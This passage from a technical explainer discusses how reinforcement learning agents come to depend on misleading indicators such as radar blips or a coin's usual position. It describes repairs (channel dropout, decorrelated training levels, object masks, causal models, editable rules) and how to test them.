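| Ignores the scanner | Aims at the aircraft | Doesn't know it is there |
| Follows the scanner, and looks for aircraft only if the scanner is blank | Aims at the blip | Finds it |
| Follows visible aircraft, and uses the scanner for the rest | Aims at the aircraft | Finds it |

The agent that ignores the scanner can't be fooled by misleading blips, but in ordinary play it has to wait for aircraft to appear or search for them blindly. In RoboTank's fog, such an agent would be nearly helpless.

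The agent that looks for aircraft only when the scanner is blank avoids that problem and passes a removal test, but it still aims by the blips whenever they appear. The last agent in the table plays as Activision's manual recommends, but it is the hardest to train because it has to learn both skills and when to use each.

### Removing the indicator from the input

The simplest method is to delete the indicator from every observation, both in training and afterwards, so that the agent can't depend on it. This worked for two groups of agents that didn't need the deleted information to play well. The symbolic Pong agents scored as well without the opponent in their object list as with it, and blacking out the scoreboard improved Sonic agents by around 10% on new levels.

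A radar game is different because the agent needs the radar to find distant enemies. A designer can compromise by erasing only the blips of aircraft that are on the main screen. The agent then has to aim by the aircraft's picture but can still use the radar to find its next target. The designer has to keep erasing these blips after training. Otherwise the agent would see blips in a part of the radar that was usually empty during training, and its training gives no indication of how it would respond.

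The designer can also remove only the indicators they have found. A Chopper Command agent without a scanner could still rely on the enemies' usual direction of attack.

### Channel dropout

Channel dropout hides one part of the observation at random during training and always shows it afterwards. For example, an agent that has to turn left or right towards a visible tank might use only the radar and turn the correct way 99% of the time. If the designer hides the radar on half of the training steps, the agent has to guess on those steps and gets 50% of them right. Its overall success rate falls to 74.5%, and it can regain the lost accuracy only by learning to recognise the tank.

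The training signal grows as well. By the earlier formula, the push towards the better action is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that action's probability. This is 0.0099 with the radar and 0.25 without it, so the average with dropout is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.0099) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25) \approx 0.13,$$

about 13 times as large as without dropout. Nearly all of this push comes from steps on which the tank's picture is the only useful source.

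The linear network from the first worked example shows what can happen next. It had settled on a weight of 0.1 for the tank's position z and 0.3 for the indicator, 3z. When the indicator reads zero, the network's output is only 0.1z instead of z, so there is an error to correct again and the tank's weight starts to grow. The average squared error over the two kinds of step is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + 3w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2,$$

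which is zero only when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. A network that took 90% of its output from the indicator ends up ignoring it.

A nonlinear network can also learn to detect when the radar is blank, look for the tank in those frames, and follow the blips in all the others. This policy loses nothing in training and passes both removal tests, but it turns the wrong way in a conflict test. Dropout therefore teaches an agent to manage without the indicator, but doesn't determine which source the agent follows when it has both.

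The designer should hide a blip only when the enemy is visible on the main screen. Otherwise the agent loses points for missing enemies it had no way of finding, and learns nothing useful from that. As in a removal test, the edit has to cover every stacked frame.

In *Reframe*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied channel dropout to a model that answers questions about images. The model can use a tool to crop part of the image and examine it in more detail, but such models often ignore the crop and answer from the original. During training, the researchers hid the original with a probability of 0.5 after the first successful use of the tool. The crop stayed visible, so the model always had a replacement. After training, the model could see the original throughout.

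The training method normally compares an attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same question. Because questions are harder without the original image, the researchers also calculated separate averages for attempts assigned to keep the image and those assigned to lose it.

Suppose an agent in a radar game averages 800 points with the radar and 400 without it. A 500-point game without the radar is a good one, but it falls below the overall average of 600, so a shared average would discourage the actions that led to it. PPO partly avoids this problem because it compares rewards with the network's own prediction, which can take into account whether the radar is blank.

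The final model scored 75.53 on a measure of how much its answers depended on what the tools returned, while four other models scored between 19.47 and 41.93. In a separate comparison of models trained only on images, access to tools added 3.82 points to the average score after training with dropout, but less than 2 points after training that rewarded only correct answers. Neither result shows the effect of dropout alone, because the training with dropout also rewarded crops that covered the relevant part of the image, and the final model went through a second stage of training.

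Simpler evidence from reinforcement learning comes from the agent that learned to search rooms alone after Borsa and colleagues began hiding its teacher.

### Breaking the correlation: the coin in CoinRun

A designer can sometimes make the indicator wrong instead of hiding it. The best-known evidence that this works comes from CoinRun, where the end of the level shows where the coin is. The agent starts on the far left and must get past enemies and other obstacles. In the original game, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the agent collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

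Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it by accident, because the coin is often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a training method called ACE, reports that a standard agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right did almost as well, collecting about 55.5%. The small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained with ACE keeps learning on levels with moved coins but receives no reward there, so the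 method could suit a designer who can collect unusual levels but can't score them.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to run to the right or to run to the wall, which had led to the same place in training. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall. The network had therefore learned two stand-ins for the coin, the rightward direction for choosing actions and the wall for predicting reward.

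The researchers then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When only 2% of the levels were changed this way, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further.

A rough calculation shows how little reward was at stake. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects 55.5% of moved coins, it misses 44.5% of them. With moved coins in 2% of levels, this costs it

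$$0.02 \times 0.445 \approx 0.9\%$$

of all the coins. A designer would hardly notice this loss in the training score, but training could still reduce it by teaching the agent to look for the coin.

In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere at test time. Agents in a similar maze experiment needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but still used its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

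One possible reason for the difference is how much reward an agent loses by following the wrong cue. An agent that heads for the corner and then looks for nearby cheese wastes only a few steps, while a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets nothing unless it turns back. If so, the share of unusual levels is a poor guide by itself, because the reward an agent loses in those levels by continuing to follow the indicator also matters.

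In a radar game, the designer could misplace the blips of visible aircraft in some training games. The reward still depends on where the aircraft really are, so an agent loses points if it aims by the blips instead of the aircraft. Unlike dropout, this rewards the agent for following the aircraft when the two disagree. The blips of distant aircraft should stay accurate, or the agent may learn to ignore the radar altogether.

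Training methods could also choose useful levels automatically. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. An agent that always runs right has almost no regret on ordinary CoinRun levels but a lot when the coin is elsewhere, so a method that favours high-regret levels will train it more often on levels where the coin has moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods while varying the share of levels that separate the real goal from its stand-in. In two of its three games, agents scored highly on ordinary levels regardless of the method or share, so those scores couldn't be used to tell which agents had learned the right goal.

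### Masks and maps of objects

The methods so far require the designer to know the indicator. Object-centric inputs might help without that knowledge, by giving the agent a simpler picture of the game. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, introduced a method called OCCAM, which works as follows:

1. A detector finds the objects in each frame and draws a box around each one.
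2. The program blanks everything outside the boxes.
3. It leaves the objects as they are (object masks), fills the boxes with white (binary masks), fills them with a colour for each type of object (class masks), or puts each type in a separate image (planes).
4. A standard network receives the last four results instead of the last four frames.

The researchers trained PPO agents on ordinary Pong, then tested them against the opponent that freezes while the ball approaches and against the invisible opponent. They used three training seeds for each input.

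| Input | Ordinary game | Opponent frozen | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.38 | Not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

All four kinds of mask let agents return the ball without seeing the opponent, even though the opponent's paddle tracked the ball as closely in their training as it did for other agents. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masks make the ball easier to use, and that a convolutional network favours the ball because it is the object that touches the agent's own paddle, but they didn't test this explanation. In terms of the first worked example, masks leave many equally good solutions and change which one training tends to find. Breaking the correlation is more dependable because it removes the bad solutions.

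The scores against the frozen opponent also vary a lot. The 95% interval for binary masks runs from −2 to 20, so some agents may still have relied on the paddle. In the 17-game study, agents with object masks scored 12 against the same opponent, not 20. A C51 agent that saw ordinary pixels scored 18 in the OCCAM experiments, although C51 lost by 13 in the 17-game study. A designer who tried masks once and got a good result could easily overestimate how much they help.

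OCCAM helps most when only the appearance of a game changes. With a red boxer and a blue opponent, the pixel agent's score in Boxing fell from 96 to −2, while the score with binary masks fell only from 99 to 96. Masks did not protect agents when the cars in Freeway stopped at the edge of the screen. Crossings fell from 33 to zero with both object masks and binary masks.

In a radar game, masks could make the problem worse. A detector that recognises blips would keep them, and showing them as white boxes on an empty background would make them easier to read. Separate image planes are more promising because the blips can have their own plane, which the designer can hide at random or edit without changing the aircraft.

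Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) studied planes, which they call object channels, in more detail in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* Agents with these inputs were substantially more robust to altered Atari games than pixel agents, and about as good at the original games. Adding the channels to the ordinary pixels also improved robustness and let agents learn from less experience. With this combination, the designer doesn't have to decide which background details the agent can do without. But the agent sees every detected object twice, so a designer who edits a blip has to edit both copies.

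### Why a list of objects is not enough

The object list did worst of all in Pong, although it gave the agent the ball's exact position. The list contains the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle. The opponent's paddle is almost always close to the ball's height, so the agent earns nearly the same reward by following either one. Listing the heights separately makes each one easy to read but doesn't make training favour the ball. As Dillies and colleagues point out, object-centric reasoning doesn't break up correlations like this one.

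Giving the agent relative positions doesn't solve this either, because the list then contains b − p and e − p, which match each other as closely as the heights did. The symbolic Pong agent's decision tree used a distance of this kind, the one between the two paddles.

Relative positions do fix a different weakness, which is sensitivity to where the scene appears on the screen. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) compared lists of screen positions with lists of positions relative to an important object, usually the player's character. When they shifted the whole scene, agents with screen positions lost 44% or 50% of their performance, depending on the network. Agents with relative positions lost at most 5%, because subtracting the player's position cancels the shift.

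On a broader set of altered Atari games, agents given screen positions lost 30% or 62%, while those given relative positions lost 4% or 7% and pixel agents lost 7%. An object list can therefore be more fragile than the pixels it replaces, and much depends on how it describes positions. But these games combine many kinds of change, so the smaller losses don't show that relative positions stop an agent from following an indicator.

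### Causal world models

An agent could also learn how the game works and plan its actions from that knowledge. COMET, the program that Dillies and colleagues used to reconstruct the rules of Pong, could supply this knowledge as formulas, with labels from a language model. For example, it can find that the ball's height changes at each step by the ball's vertical speed. An agent that knows this rule can predict the ball's height n steps ahead:

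$$b_n = b_0 + n v,$$

where $b_0$ is the current height and v is the vertical speed, as long as the ball doesn't bounce. The opponent's paddle doesn't appear in the formula, so freezing or hiding the opponent wouldn't change the prediction.

This depends on finding the right formulas, and COMET made a mistake in Freeway as well as in Pong. It used a memory value that is −1 throughout the game as if it controlled the cars' speed, although changing that value doesn't affect their speed. Dillies and colleagues don't report any agent trained with COMET's models, so it is unclear how much the models would improve play.

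A causal model would help less in a game with a radar. In Pong, a player can ignore the opponent when returning the ball. In a radar game, the enemy's true position determines both its picture and its blip. A player who can't see that position has to infer it from the picture, the blip or both, and using either is consistent with a correct causal model. COMET avoids this problem by reading the true position from the game's memory, which an agent that has only the screen can't do.

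### Editable rules

If a policy consists of readable rules, a designer can correct a bad rule directly instead of retraining the agent. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this semi-automatically. A language model reads records of failed attempts and proposes a small change to one part of the rules. For example, if a household robot keeps trying to put an object into a closed cabinet, the change might be a new rule to open the cabinet first. The language model takes no part in choosing actions after training.

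The system tests each change before accepting it. If K is the current set of rules and K′ the edited one, the main condition is

$$M_{\text{focus}}(K') > M_{\text{focus}}(K) \quad \text{and} \quad M_{\text{protect}}(K') \geq M_{\text{protect}}(K),$$

where the first measure is success on the tasks that the change should fix and the second is success on tasks that it must not harm. A change can also pass if the first measure stays the same but another measure chosen in advance improves, such as the number of invalid actions.

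In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the system started with no task rules and added 13 in three rounds. The last round raised the number of cleaning, heating and cooling tasks it solved from 0 to all 75, and the system could still solve the 59 tasks it had solved in earlier rounds. Cao and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms, but not Atari games or redundant indicators.

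The method suits the symbolic Pong agent, whose rule about the opponent's paddle is visible in its decision tree. A designer could replace that rule with one about the ball. But the new rule might score no better than the old one in ordinary Pong, and the system could then reject the repair. The designer would have to include games with a frozen opponent as tasks to fix and ordinary games as tasks to protect.

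Readable rules also don't guarantee that the agent uses the right part of the screen. A rule may be to aim at the aircraft, while a separate neural network locates the "aircraft" from the scanner display. Editing the rule wouldn't fix this, so the designer would have to test the network too.

### Checking a repair

After any of these repairs, the designer should repeat all four conditions (both sources present, object hidden, indicator hidden, conflict), not only the test that the agent failed. An agent trained with channel dropout will probably pass when the radar disappears, but may still follow a misplaced blip. An agent that now ignores the radar will pass the conflict test but may play worse in fog or against distant enemies, so the designer should test it in those games too. The designer should compare several repaired agents with several unrepaired ones that have had the same amount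 of training, because extra training alone may change an agent's behaviour.

The changes in the test should also differ from those in training. Suppose a designer trains a Pong agent against an ordinary opponent in half of its games and a frozen one in the other half. The agent could learn to look for the ball when the opponent's paddle is still and to follow the paddle when it moves. It would then pass the frozen-opponent test but fail against an opponent that moves at random.

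Fixing an agent's dependence on one indicator can also make it depend on another. In an invented example, a designer trains Chopper Command agents with misplaced blips on the scanner, and they learn to aim correctly whatever it shows. The designer then tests them with enemy formations arriving from the left, when in training the formations always came from the right. If the old agents turn the wrong way 5% of the time and the new ones 40%, the new agents have partly replaced their reliance on the scanner with reliance on the usual direction of attack.

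For this reason, the designer should leave at least one known indicator unchanged during training and alter it only in the test. With three known indicators, the designer can train three groups of agents, leaving a different indicator unchanged for each group. The fast training that Delfosse and colleagues report for JAXtari makes this practical. If each group can cope when the test alters the indicator that stayed unchanged in its training, the agents are more likely to cope with an indicator that nobody has listed. If they fail, the repair probably works only for the indicators that the designer already knew about.
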